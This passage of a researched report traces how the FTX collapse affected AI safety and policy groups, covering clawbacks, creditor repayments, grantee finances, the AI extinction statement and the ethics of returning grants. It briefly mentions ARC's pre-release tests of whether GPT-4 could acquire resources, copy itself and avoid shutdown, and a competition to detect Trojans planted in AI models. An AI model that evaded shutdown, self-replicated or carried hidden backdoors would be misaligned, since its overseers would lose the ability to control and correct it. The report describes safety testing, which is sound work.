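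The advice was sensible for each grantee but hurt the field as a whole. Groups that followed it could not use their grants in early 2023, when demand for AI policy work was rising, even if the estate never wrote to them.

### The estate asks for the money

The estate first publicly asked recipients to return money on 19 December 2022. FTX (2022) announced that some recipients had already asked how to do so, gave an email address for others who wanted to, and said it intended to sue those who did not return it voluntarily.

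On 5 February 2023, FTX (2023) announced that it was sending confidential messages to politicians, political funds and other recipients, asking them to return the money by 28 February. This time it only "reserve[d] the right" to sue. The change in wording may mean little, but the estate did not sue everyone who kept a grant.

According to Cleary's report, the estate's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, gave him a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX companies. The firm pursued the largest first and then the next largest, and worked with a second firm, Landis Rath & Cobb, on smaller ones. It concluded that further action on the smallest donations would probably cost more than it could recover.

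Together the two firms contacted over 300 non-profits, which had received more than $200 million. Part of the negotiation was establishing that the money had come from FTX. When recipients were less cooperative, the lawyers used Rule 2004, a bankruptcy procedure for obtaining documents and testimony. The Center for AI Safety was the subject of one such request.

By March 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing them. They made up roughly a sixth of the organizations it had contacted, and the sum was about a third of the money those groups had received. The average repayment was about $1.4 million, twice the average received by the non-profits contacted, which would make sense if the lawyers began with the largest sums. The figures do not show how many recipients had refused, how many were still negotiating, or what share of its grant a typical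 group returned. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, also settled.

It was unclear which donations were too small to pursue. Open Philanthropy's counsel, who posts on the forum as Molly, knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters. She did not know the estate's cutoff and was unsure how much comfort those recipients should take from the report. The Future Fund's 119 grants below $50,000 averaged about $17,000, and a contested lawsuit could easily cost more than that. Sending a letter cost much less, and a student who received one might still have to pay for a lawyer's advice.

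The estate also filed suits over charitable money. One concerned $71 million that allegedly went through the foundation and a Bahamian entity called Latona into life-science companies. The defendants included Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund's Nick Beckstead, and the estate alleged that they had hoped to profit from the investments. By the time of Cleary's report, it had settled all its claims in that suit except those against Bankman-Fried. In another suit, against Bankman-Fried's parents, the estate alleged, among other things, that his father had directed more than $5.5 million to Stanford University, his employer, to win its favour.

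Both cases involved alleged self-dealing by insiders, so they are poor guides to the risk for an ordinary research group. But recipients without such ties to FTX could also end up in court, as the prediction market company Manifold did.

### The deadline of November 2024

The estate had until November 2024, two years after its bankruptcy filing, to bring clawback suits. After that date passed, Open Philanthropy's counsel wrote that the estate could have tried to extend the deadline but apparently had not. She thought most recipients were now safe, including those who had received a demand letter but no lawsuit. Neither a demand letter nor the negotiation that follows it extends the deadline.

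There were two clear exceptions. The estate could continue suits it had already filed, and some recipients had signed tolling agreements, which paused the deadline for suing, typically so that both sides could keep negotiating.

The estate could sue grantees outside the United States in a US court, but if they had no assets there, it might need a foreign court to enforce the judgment, which would be worth the expense only for a large grant. It might instead sue under the law of the grantee's country. A grantee in New Zealand noted that the time limit for suing there was six years, though he doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers to recover a small sum. The risk was probably slight for individuals and somewhat more serious for a foreign organization with a large grant.

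The uncertainty ended too late to help anyone plan for 2023. After the deadline had passed, one recipient of a small grant wrote that they had donated all of it to GiveDirectly and a fund for charities recommended by GiveWell, rather than spending it on the work FTX had meant it to support.

### Did the creditors get their money back?

FTX's customers recovered far more than almost anyone expected in 2022. Soon after the bankruptcy, investors could buy customers' claims for as little as three cents on the dollar, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Sullivan & Cromwell. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) reported that an FTX lawyer told the court in early 2024 that full repayment was "an objective within reach" but not guaranteed.

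Payments under the bankruptcy plan began in February 2025. FTX announced a fourth distribution of about $2.2 billion for 31 March 2026 (FTX, 2026) and a fifth of about $900 million for 31 July (FTX, 2026). The table shows cumulative payments as a share of each group's approved claims. The July figures come from Unchained's *FTX to send roughly $900 million to creditors in fifth distribution*.

| Creditors | After March 2026 | After July 2026 |
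|---|---|---|
| International customers | 96% | 105% |
| US customers | 100% | 105% |
| General unsecured creditors and crypto lenders | 100% | 103% |
| Small "convenience" claims | 120% | 120% |

Any payment above 100% of a claim is interest. PwC's *Announcement* (2025), about FTX's Bahamian company, describes the 120% for small claims as the full claim plus interest since the bankruptcy.

The Anthropic shares contributed a good deal to this recovery. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell two thirds of the stake for $884 million. At that price the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times the $500 million it had cost. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported that the largest buyer was an investment company linked to the government of Abu Dhabi, which agreed to buy nearly $500 million worth. The trading firm Jane Street agreed to buy nearly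 $100 million worth.

Axios had suggested the stake could fetch well over $2 billion, apparently assuming that FTX still owned the same share of Anthropic as when it invested. At the $3.4 billion valuation Axios gives, $500 million would have bought nearly 15% of the company, but Unchained put the stake at 8%. Later funding rounds had probably diluted it.

Besides the money from Anthropic, the estate benefited from a strong recovery in crypto prices and raised up to $1.9 billion by selling its SOL tokens, the currency of the Solana network. Sullivan & Cromwell also negotiated a settlement of $24 billion in US tax claims for $200 million in cash and a $685 million claim that ranked behind other creditors.

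Some creditors deny that they were made whole. Their claims were for the dollar value of their holdings in November 2022, when crypto prices were low. A customer whose coin was worth $100 then and $300 at repayment would get $105. People who sold their claims early for a few cents on the dollar also missed the repayment, which went to the buyers.

Others objected to how the estate sold its assets. Fortune's *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (2024) reported that the estate had sold the SOL for $64 a token when the market price was about $177. At the market price, the tokens would have been worth over $5 billion. Louis d'Origny, an FTX customer who ran a platform for buying claims, thought the estate should have sold them gradually. The comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because a sale that large would have pushed the price down, but creditors still gave up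 most of any later gain.

The repayments also call the clawbacks into question, because the estate was collecting money from charities while it moved towards paying its creditors more than 100% of their claims. The strongest defence is that customers had gone without their money for years and were entitled to interest. The estate also could not know in early 2023 how high crypto prices would rise. Even so, the $70 million it had collected from non-profits by March 2024 equalled only about 3% of the fourth distribution. That added little to what creditors received, but returning a whole grant could take most of a research group's budget.

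## The Legal Priorities Project: losing a main funder

The Future Fund awarded the Legal Priorities Project $1.18 million in 2022, slightly more than the group spent that year. The group survived FTX's collapse, turned to AI and became the Institute for Law & AI, which spent $5.1 million in 2025. The group's worst period came at the end of 2023, when it had enough cash for less than two months even though demand for work on AI law had been rising for a year.

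### A legal research group with broad interests

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in about 2018, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. Researchers at Harvard, including the group's director, Christoph Winter, set up the organization in 2020. They wanted to study how the law could reduce existential risk and protect future generations, and to get other lawyers to do the same.

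In 2022 the group had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff, of whom 3.6 did research. Two of its five directors worked at OpenAI. Its spending rose from about $439,000 in 2021 to $1.14 million in 2022, according to tax filing data on ProPublica's page *Legal Priorities Inc*.

Most of the Legal Priorities Project's work was not about AI. Its annual report for 2022 listed 20 papers and blog posts, and judging by their titles, five were about AI. The others covered subjects such as whether people in different cultures support legal rights for future generations, and how US agencies should count catastrophic risks when they weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. Jonas Schuett, who wrote one of the AI papers, moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI that year.

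The group attracted students easily. Its first Summer Institute, a week in Oxford in September 2022, drew 473 applications for 35 places. Experienced researchers were much harder to find. The group advertised for senior researchers in early 2022, received 79 applications and hired one person, Matthijs Maas, to work on law and AI. It said its main bottleneck was the shortage of senior legal researchers who already knew about longtermism or existential risk, so money was not the only limit on its growth.

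### Dependence on the Future Fund

The smaller of the two grants, $480,000, was meant to fund continuing research and outreach, including two new hires and the summer institute. The larger, $700,000, was for a year of salaries and operating expenses. The larger grant was also harder to do without, because a charity can postpone a summer institute but has to pay salaries every month.

As of July 2022, the EA Forum listed three funders of the group: the Future Fund with nearly $1.2 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund with over $260,000, and EA Funds with over $130,000. The Future Fund accounted for 75% of the total of about $1.57 million.

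This figure combines awards from different years and leaves out other income. According to the tax data, the group received about $2.37 million in contributions from 2020 to 2022. That is up to about $800,000 more than the three funders' total, although some of that extra money may have arrived after July. The two FTX grants equal 50% of all contributions since the group's founding and 81% of contributions in 2022 alone. All of these percentages assume that FTX paid the grants in full.

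They also leave out $137,500 that the Future Fund awarded for the cost-benefit analysis essay contest that the group ran. The group gave six papers prizes of $2,500 to $30,000.

### Did FTX pay?

The group said very little about the collapse in its annual report, which it wrote after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. It reported that morale had stayed high "including during stressful developments", without saying what these were. It also wrote that it had relied mainly on large grantmakers in effective altruism and that some of them had recently scaled down, which understates FTX's bankruptcy. The group offered major donors and close collaborators a private version of the report with confidential updates. This reticence is understandable, since the FTX estate was asking charities for money at the time and a public account of what the group had received could have helped the estate's lawyers.

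Neither the public report nor the tax data show how much of the $1.18 million arrived. FTX probably paid at least part of the $480,000 grant, because the event went ahead and the timing fits. The group said that funding for the Summer Institute became available in late April 2022.

The group's income is a second clue to how much of the two grants it received. Contributions were $750,000 in 2021, $1.46 million in 2022 and $871,000 in 2023. If other donors gave about as much in 2022 as in the years on either side, roughly $590,000 to $710,000 would have come from the two grants, or 50% to 60% of their total. But other donors may have given much less that year, because a group with a year's costs covered has less reason to raise more money. In that case the figures would also fit full payment. They may also overstate what arrived, because charities often record a firm promise as income before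 they have the cash.

It is also unclear whether the group returned any money. Its total liabilities were about $65,000 at the end of 2022 and $36,000 at the end of 2023, so it had not recorded a large debt to the estate on either date. It could still have left FTX money unspent in case of a clawback, since unspent money would not appear as a liability.

In 2023 the group spent $153,000 more than it took in, yet its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) fell by $502,000. ProPublica gives no reason for the other $348,000. It could be a repayment to the FTX estate, a write-off of a promised grant that never came, or an accounting correction unrelated to FTX.

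### A year on thin reserves

The group aimed to raise at least $1.1 million in 2023, in line with its reserves policy, to operate at its current size for another year. It started the year with net assets of $728,000, enough for seven to eight months at its 2022 rate of spending. Grantees were being advised not to spend money from FTX, and this applied to any part of those assets that came from FTX.

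| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $750,000 | $439,000 | $414,000 |
| 2022 | $1,459,000 | $1,145,000 | $728,000 |
| 2023 | $963,000 | $1,117,000 | $226,000 |
| 2024 | $7,853,000 | $2,055,000 | $6,023,000 |

The group's total revenue for 2023 was about $137,000 below the target. Contributions fell by 40%. The group made up a little of this by selling research services for $93,000, an idea it had raised in the annual report. Open Philanthropy, which ran an emergency process for FTX grantees, has recommended three grants to the group over the years, totaling $279,000, less than a quarter of what the Future Fund had awarded.

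The group's spending fell by only 2% in 2023 because it ran down its reserves. Its tax filings, reproduced on the website Siviq, show that it began 2024 with $168,000 in cash.

The collapse did not clearly end any of the group's programmes. The group paused some of its outreach after September 2022, but this was before FTX failed, and it blamed a lack of staff. It also cited staff capacity as the reason it planned another Summer Institute of about 35 people for 2023, after considering an expansion to as many as 100.

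The collapse more likely delayed hiring. The group hoped to add one to three people in 2023 if it had the resources, ideally including a senior researcher with a background in US law to work on risks from advanced AI. It planned no formal hiring round. By 2024 it was paying a research fellow, Charlie Bullock, who has since written about whether federal law should override state AI laws. It had also made Cullen O'Keefe, one of the two directors from OpenAI, its director of research. If the Future Fund's money had been secure, the group might have filled such posts a year earlier, while Congress was holding its first hearings on ChatGPT. That is far from certain, because the group had struggled to hire senior people in early 2022, when money seemed plentiful.

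### Why the group turned to AI

The group announced in its 2022 annual report that AI would become more central to its research. One possible explanation is that the collapse removed much of the money for longtermist legal research, which left AI as the easier subject to raise money for. Another is that ChatGPT created demand for people who understood AI law.

The Legal Priorities Project began shifting toward AI before the FTX bankruptcy and the release of ChatGPT. The group dated the start of the shift to 2022, and Maas published an introduction to strategies for governing advanced AI on 2 July of that year, four months before the bankruptcy and almost five before ChatGPT. Four of the group's eight main research projects under way for 2023 were about AI. In one of them, Maas and Winter planned to ask whether existing legal principles oblige companies to test large language models for safety.

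The group gave five reasons for changing its priorities:

- It now expected very powerful AI systems much sooner.
- ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 had made legal academics and policymakers take AI more seriously.
- Researchers increasingly agreed on which measures would reduce the risks, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power.
- Academics and policymakers had become less receptive to explicitly longtermist work "since the FTX crisis".
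- Its research on legal protection for future generations had gone well enough that it expected further work to achieve less.

Only the fourth reason concerns FTX, and it is about reputation. The Legal Priorities Project did not list lost funding as a reason. The first reason seems to have changed its plans the most. If powerful AI systems were coming soon, an American company would probably build them, so US law mattered more. Academic journals were also too slow, so the group planned to write more reports for decision-makers.

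This explanation warrants some scepticism. The group was asking for donations when it wrote this, and saying that its old research had succeeded would appeal to donors more than saying that nobody would fund it any more. Many of the remaining donors also cared a great deal about AI. But if the group changed subject to attract money, it did not benefit immediately, because its income fell in the year it announced the change and recovered only in 2024.

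New demand and shorter forecasts therefore better explain why the group chose AI. The FTX collapse probably matters more in explaining why it stopped talking about longtermism. In 2022 the group organized a conference on longtermism and the law and launched a Law & Longtermism Network. Its 2024 tax filing describes an "independent think tank" on the legal challenges of AI that promotes "security, welfare, and the rule of law", and does not mention future generations. Greater interest in AI alone would have given the group less reason to drop the older language so completely.

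### The Institute for Law & AI

By the time of that filing, the group was operating as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), though its legal name was still Legal Priorities Inc. Its revenue rose to $7.9 million in 2024, eight times the previous year's. It ended the year with $6 million in net assets, more than five times what it had spent in 2023.

According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025, and it expected to grow by another 50% in 2026. It received 6,089 applications for its research fellowships that year, up from 638 in 2024. Policymakers were also using its work. Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety chapter of a code of practice that helps AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act. In Washington, staff briefed congressional aides on a proposed moratorium on state AI laws and argued that the moratorium might break the Senate's Byrd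 Rule, which limits what a budget bill can contain. This is the group's own account of its influence, but the 2022 team had hardly begun to offer this kind of practical legal advice.

Most of the new money came through the National Philanthropic Trust. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a funding profile drawn from tax filings, lists $5.0 million in two grants from the trust in 2023 and 2024, equal to about two thirds of the group's contributions in 2024. The trust manages accounts for donors, who recommend where their money should go, so the listing does not show who gave the money or how many donors there were. LawAI describes its supporters as a diverse group of organizations and individuals but does not name them. In early 2023 the group wrote that it wanted to avoid relying on one or a few donors, and admitted that this was difficult for anyone working on neglected subjects. The public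 figures do not show whether it has done so.

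## The Center for AI Safety: from FTX money to the extinction statement

Unlike the Legal Priorities Project, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had plenty of cash when FTX failed. But nearly all of it had come from FTX, and the FTX estate later tried to find out what the group had done with it. Meanwhile, new grants from Open Philanthropy kept the group well funded. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The statement made the group one of the best known in the debate, although it had done almost no policy work before then.

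### A technical group with one main donor

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded the group, which dates its formation to April 2022. It had five employees at the end of that year, according to its tax filing, reproduced in Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*.

The group reported no policy work and no payments to lobbyists in 2022, although its stated mission included "promoting safety standards". It was then a technical safety group that also tried to bring new researchers into the field, and not yet an AI governance group. It held a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that drew more than 140 papers. It also ran a competition to detect Trojans, which are hidden behaviours deliberately planted in an AI model, and received over 1,200 submissions from 70 teams. That year it started a fellowship for philosophers to criticize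 and improve the ideas behind AI safety research.

According to the estate, FTX paid the Center for AI Safety at least $6.5 million between May and September 2022, so the first money arrived within about two months of the group's founding. These payments may have been the one AI grant that the Future Fund's own staff had found by June 2022, but this is a guess based on timing and size.

The group's tax filing supports the estate's figure but does not prove it, because the filing does not name the donors. The group reported revenue of $6,660,060 for 2022, including $6,658,500 in donations. If FTX gave exactly $6.5 million, it supplied 98% of the donations, and all other donors together gave $158,500.

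The $5.16 million that Open Philanthropy awarded the group in November 2022 almost certainly counted as income for 2023. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists two grants for 2023 from Good Ventures, the Moskovitz foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. They total $9,185,729, exactly the sum of the November award and another from April 2023. If the group had counted the November award as 2022 income, FTX could have given no more than about $1.5 million.

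The group spent $816,760 in 2022 and ended the year with $5.9 million in cash. If the estate's figure is right, at least $5.7 million of that must have come from FTX. In the debate over whether grantees should return their money, Yudkowsky objected to returning pay for work already done. His objection applied to only a small part of this grant, because the group had not yet spent most of it.

Even so, the group could not have repaid everything at the end of 2022. It would have been about $600,000 short, even with nothing kept back for salaries. Its liabilities were $100,114, all ordinary bills and accrued expenses, so it had not recorded a debt to the estate. US accounting rules generally require a charity to record such a debt only when a loss is probable and the charity can estimate it, and few grantees could have estimated theirs that early. The group spent $18,083 on lawyers in 2022.

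### Why the payment dates mattered

Some of the payments came before 13 August 2022, when the 90-day window for preference claims began, and some came after. Press reports of the estate's filing do not give the date or size of each payment, so it is unclear how much FTX paid within the window. If it paid evenly over the five months, the share would have been about a third of the money, or $2.1 million. If it paid most of the grant at the start, the share could have been close to zero.

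This made less difference than it might seem, because the estate could try to recover all of the payments as fraudulent transfers.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy made four awards to the group in the twelve months from November 2022:

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
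| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant" of about a year's operating support |
| **Total** | **$12,485,288** | |

The total is nearly twice what FTX had paid. The first three awards, all made before the extinction statement, came to $10.6 million. With those awards and its cash from the end of 2022, the group could have repaid FTX in full and still had about $10 million, minus whatever it had spent in 2023. Open Philanthropy's support for the Legal Priorities Project was much smaller.

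The first award may not have been a rescue. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* gives only the month and does not mention FTX. A funder would not normally approve $5 million for a seven-month-old organization within three weeks, so Open Philanthropy may have been considering the grant before the collapse. The February award looks more like a replacement for FTX money. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*, that award also supported prizes for competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, which had ended in December. The group may have planned to pay for the prizes with FTX money and then found that it could not safely do so.

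The funder's descriptions of the group also changed. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy described the group's work as "technical research and field-building". By April 2023, Good Ventures was describing it as "research, field-building, and advocacy". The group had therefore added public advocacy, or at least told its main funder about it, before the extinction statement came out.

Funders normally make exit grants when they are ending regular support and want to give the recipient time to find other donors. Open Philanthropy did not explain its decision. It made the award in the same month as the estate's court filing, but no published source connects the two.

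Other donors gave much less. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* lists $909,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate. Grantable counts $13.0 million in grants from nine grantmakers over 2023 and 2024, 71% of it from Good Ventures, which had replaced FTX as the group's dominant donor. The others include OpenAI's non-profit arm, which gave $333,333 in 2024.

### A sentence of 22 words

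David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Cambridge, first proposed the statement, according to a CNN report republished by WRAL TechWire (2023). The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority".

The statement was deliberately short because, Hendrycks said, it had to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and what to do about them. The organizers had not wanted to promote a long list of possible measures, he explained in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) in *The New York Times*. He also told *Fortune* that people might object to small details in a longer text.

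More than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed the pause letter of March 2023, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. An executive at one of those companies could hardly call for a halt to training without being asked to stop it at their own company. The extinction statement avoided this problem because it did not require its signatories to do anything.

The organizers began with a few prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his research on neural networks. He had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The statement then reached several of the main AI companies, where some employees signed it. It had more than 350 signatures when the group published it on 30 May.

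Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement. So did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Meta's Yann LeCun, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. LeCun did not sign, and no leader at Meta had signed by then. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

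Hendrycks described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. That description fits the wider group of signatories better than it fits Altman, who had told a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that the technology could go "quite wrong". In the week before the statement, he and two other OpenAI executives had also proposed an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

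### How governments and the press responded

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was looking "very carefully" at it. Eight days later he announced that Britain would host the summit later held at Bletchley Park. When reporters asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the statement, she said more generally that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be reduced before people could seize its opportunities.

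The statement's effect is hard to isolate. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had already met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month to discuss regulation, and planning for the international summit announced eight days after the statement must have begun before it. The statement probably made it easier for politicians to talk about extinction without sounding eccentric, because they could now point to hundreds of experts and the heads of the AI companies. There is much less reason to think it determined any particular policy.

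Many journalists were sceptical. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) argued that the statement's lack of detail probably attracted Altman and Amodei, since it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the statement omitted what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought they were, how to reduce them and who should be responsible. It added that Altman, despite calling for regulation, had recently threatened to leave Europe over the EU's planned AI rules before partly backing down.

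The marketing theory explains some signatures much better than others, since Hinton had just given up his job at Google and many of the academics had no AI product to sell. But the complaint about vagueness is fair regardless of motive. The organizers had left out policy content to get more signatures, so a company could sign and still oppose any specific law. Hendrycks told Fortune he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policies that could reduce the risks.

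Others objected to the subject itself because they thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity, and they worried more about biased or false answers from existing systems. Hendrycks replied that societies could manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. His reply is a good answer to the claim that the two concerns are incompatible, but a weaker one to the worry that officials have limited time and will spend it on whichever danger gets the most press coverage.

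### Money, contacts and timing

The group did not publish what the statement cost, but it cannot have been much. The work involved writing a sentence, building a web page, contacting several hundred people, checking their identities and answering journalists. Open Philanthropy's exit grant gives a rough upper limit. If $1.87 million would run the whole organization for a year, a month cost about $155,000. If every employee had worked only on the statement for two months, it would have cost around $310,000, less than 5% of what FTX had paid, and the true cost was probably far lower.

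The statement still required money indirectly. The Center for AI Safety had paid staff who could verify hundreds of signatures, which a professor working alone may not have time to do. FTX had paid for most of the center's first year, including the work that introduced it to machine learning researchers. Some of the contacts the center used in May 2023 may have come from its NeurIPS workshop.

For a statement like this, contacts were harder to get than money. The Legal Priorities Project had a larger budget in 2022 and could have afforded a similar one, but a group of lawyers would have had more trouble persuading famous AI scientists to sign first than Hendrycks, who worked in their field. It may also have helped that the Center for AI Safety was little known and had not organized the pause letter, so signing its statement did not imply support for a pause.

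The timing was just as important, and the group did not control it. The statement came out six months after the release of ChatGPT, when millions of people had used a chatbot, Hinton had resigned from Google, and Altman had just asked the Senate for regulation. In May 2022, the same statement would probably have attracted many of the same academics, but fewer executives and very little press.

The FTX collapse did little to limit the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's most influential act of 2023. Without Open Philanthropy's support, the center would have had to either spend money it might owe or cut back just as public interest grew. The statement increased demand for detailed policy proposals but didn't include any. Writing them took specialists months of paid work, so a shortage of money could do much more damage to that work than to the statement.

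### The estate's request for documents

In May, neither Roose's article nor the group's press release mentioned FTX's connection to the group. The connection drew attention on 25 October 2023, when the FTX estate asked the Delaware bankruptcy court for a subpoena. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that the estate wanted information about the payments and any contracts behind them.

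The estate's lawyers wrote that the group had "rejected the Debtors' requests to voluntarily provide an accounting" of the money, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). By their account, a phone call on 22 August and emails between 2 and 6 October did not resolve the dispute, and a formal request for further talks, sent on 10 October, got no answer. The Delaware court's rules require a party to try to reach agreement before asking for such an order, which is probably why the lawyers listed these contacts.

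This account comes only from the estate. The group had not replied to PYMNTS when the article appeared, and no public response has come to light. Declining to explain how it had used the money is also different from refusing to return it. A lawyer might well advise withholding records that could help the estate build a case, at least until the estate offered a release from further claims.

Some of the information the estate wanted soon became public anyway. The Internal Revenue Service received the group's 2022 tax filing on 15 November 2023, three weeks after the motion. The filing showed that most of the money was still in the bank at the end of 2022, but it did not cover what happened to the money after that.

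The outcome does not appear to be public, and no widely reported court order, lawsuit or settlement names the group. The estate may have settled with it privately, as it did with many other non-profits. It may also have let the claim lapse when the deadline for new suits passed in November 2024, or agreed with the group to extend that deadline. A settlement seems most likely, because the estate pursued the largest donations first and $6.5 million was about ten times the average for the non-profits it contacted. This is an inference from the estate's general practice and does not show how much, if anything, the group repaid.

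The news reports linked the money to the group's message. PYMNTS discussed the $6.5 million, then Bankman-Fried's belief in effective altruism, then the extinction statement, which it described as a call for "greater regulation", although the statement does not mention regulation. Nover, in *Hard Numbers*, a news roundup for GZERO Media, described the donation as coming from a "devotee of effective altruism". Digital Money Box's *FTX Ramps Up Restitution Efforts, Subpoenas AI Firm CAIS Over $6.5M Investment* wrongly described the charity as an AI company and the donation as an investment. It also reported that FTX had already issued the subpoena, when FTX was still requesting it.

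Bankman-Fried had funded much of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, and it was reasonable for journalists to report that. His companies' last payment came at least seven months before the statement, and its early signatories had their own reasons to sign, but a reader could easily have concluded that he had paid for the statement too. The story also came at an awkward time, because the FTX estate filed its motion a week before the Bletchley summit, where the risks in the statement were on the agenda.

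By then the group was moving further into policy. Its separate lobbying organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had two employees at the end of 2023 and promoted federal and state laws on AI risk, according to Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*. In 2024 the fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. The governor vetoed it.

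## The Alignment Research Center and Manifold: returning the money or contesting the claim

The Center for AI Safety never publicly explained what it would do with its FTX money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a technical safety group in Berkeley, publicly promised within weeks of the bankruptcy to return its entire $1.25 million grant. Manifold, a prediction market company, gave away most of a $500,000 grant through a charity programme and was still fighting the FTX estate in court in September 2026. Neither was an AI governance group, but every governance group with FTX money also had to choose between returning it and contesting the estate's claim.

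### ARC returns its grant

Alignment Research Center (ARC) staff wrote that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. They expected that it might take some time to learn how to return it responsibly, so ARC set it aside in the meantime. ARC left open the possibility of changing its decision if, for example, customers and creditors unexpectedly got everything back.

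By early 2024 that no longer looked far-fetched, but ARC returned the grant that year, after deducting its legal and administrative expenses. It did not say how much it deducted or whether the estate had demanded the money. Keeping the money would have been risky, because in November 2024 the estate sued over grants around half the size of ARC's.

ARC called the decision "particularly straightforward" in its own case because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organizations that had spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have done and had worse prospects of raising more. ARC's example is therefore a poor guide to what a group like the Legal Priorities Project should have done.

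Returning the money does not seem to have held back ARC's most influential work of 2023. Besides its theoretical research, ARC had a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave this team access to test whether the model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself to other machines and avoid being shut down. In preliminary tests, the model was not effective at these tasks.

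That September the team proposed that AI companies commit in advance to strengthening their safeguards as their models became more capable. The British government included a similar practice in a paper it published just before the Bletchley summit. The team became a separate non-profit, METR, at the end of the year. ARC did not say what work the FTX grant was for, so it is unclear whether the testing ever depended on that money.

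### The ethical argument

The argument for returning FTX money rested on property rights. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, written by an outsider to effective altruism, argued that people can't cooperate if any of them may take another's goods whenever they see a better use for them. On this view, Bankman-Fried had no right to give the money away, so his agreements with grantees were illegitimate, and it did not matter how much good a grantee could do with the remaining money.

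The author also had a tactical reason. An innocent beneficiary has a harder time explaining themselves than an innocent victim does, so the movement could distance itself from Bankman-Fried more easily if it could say how much it had voluntarily given back.

That argument was mainly about unspent money. Another critic argued in *If you received FTX grant money you should return it* that all the grants, spent or not, were the proceeds of crime, and that anyone who kept one was ratifying the fraud.

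In *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money*, Yudkowsky treated a grant as payment for a service. He compared researchers who had done their work to an electricity company, which nobody expects to refund a fraudulent customer's old bills. He took the same view of people who were still going to do the work. He thought those who no longer could might return some of the money once it was clear that FTX's customers would receive it, but should keep enough to cover a month's job search.

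The comparison to an electricity company does not fit the law very well, though it is persuasive to someone who had lived on a grant for six months. The company supplies power to the customer who pays for it, whereas most grantees supplied research to the public.

It was also unclear what counted as spent. One forum user gave the example of an organization that had $3 million when it received $1 million from FTX, and had since spent $2 million. It could claim to have spent all of the FTX money, or none of it. The user leaned towards half, because the organization had spent half of its combined $4 million, but admitted that calculating month by month might give a different answer.

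The same user doubted that all of the Future Fund's money was stolen, since FTX had also run a real business. They suggested that if creditors recovered most of their losses in other ways, it might be fair for grantees to return only a fraction of their grants, such as 20%. They also worried that lawyers would take much of the returned money. The original author replied that nobody had given grantees the authority to make such judgements. In the author's view, grantees should follow the official bankruptcy process and keep the money in a deposit account in the meantime, without investing it.

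The practical objection was that a grantee without a release from the estate might have to pay twice. Readers of *Process for returning FTX funds announced* had reason to worry about this because the FTX Foundation had apparently not filed for bankruptcy itself, so it was uncertain whether its grants should go back to the bankrupt companies at all.

ARC's approach to unspent money addressed both sides' concerns reasonably well, because it preserved the money for customers and avoided paying the wrong party. But ARC could afford to go without the money for a year or more, as this approach required, and many other organizations could not.

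Some grantees settled. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research on existential risk, gave back everything it had received, as it announced in *BERI returns all FTX funds*. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, returned about $1.7 million of the roughly $4.2 million it had received, according to Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold. Chen thought Lightcone had also paid perhaps $600,000 in legal fees, which would be about a third of the amount it returned.

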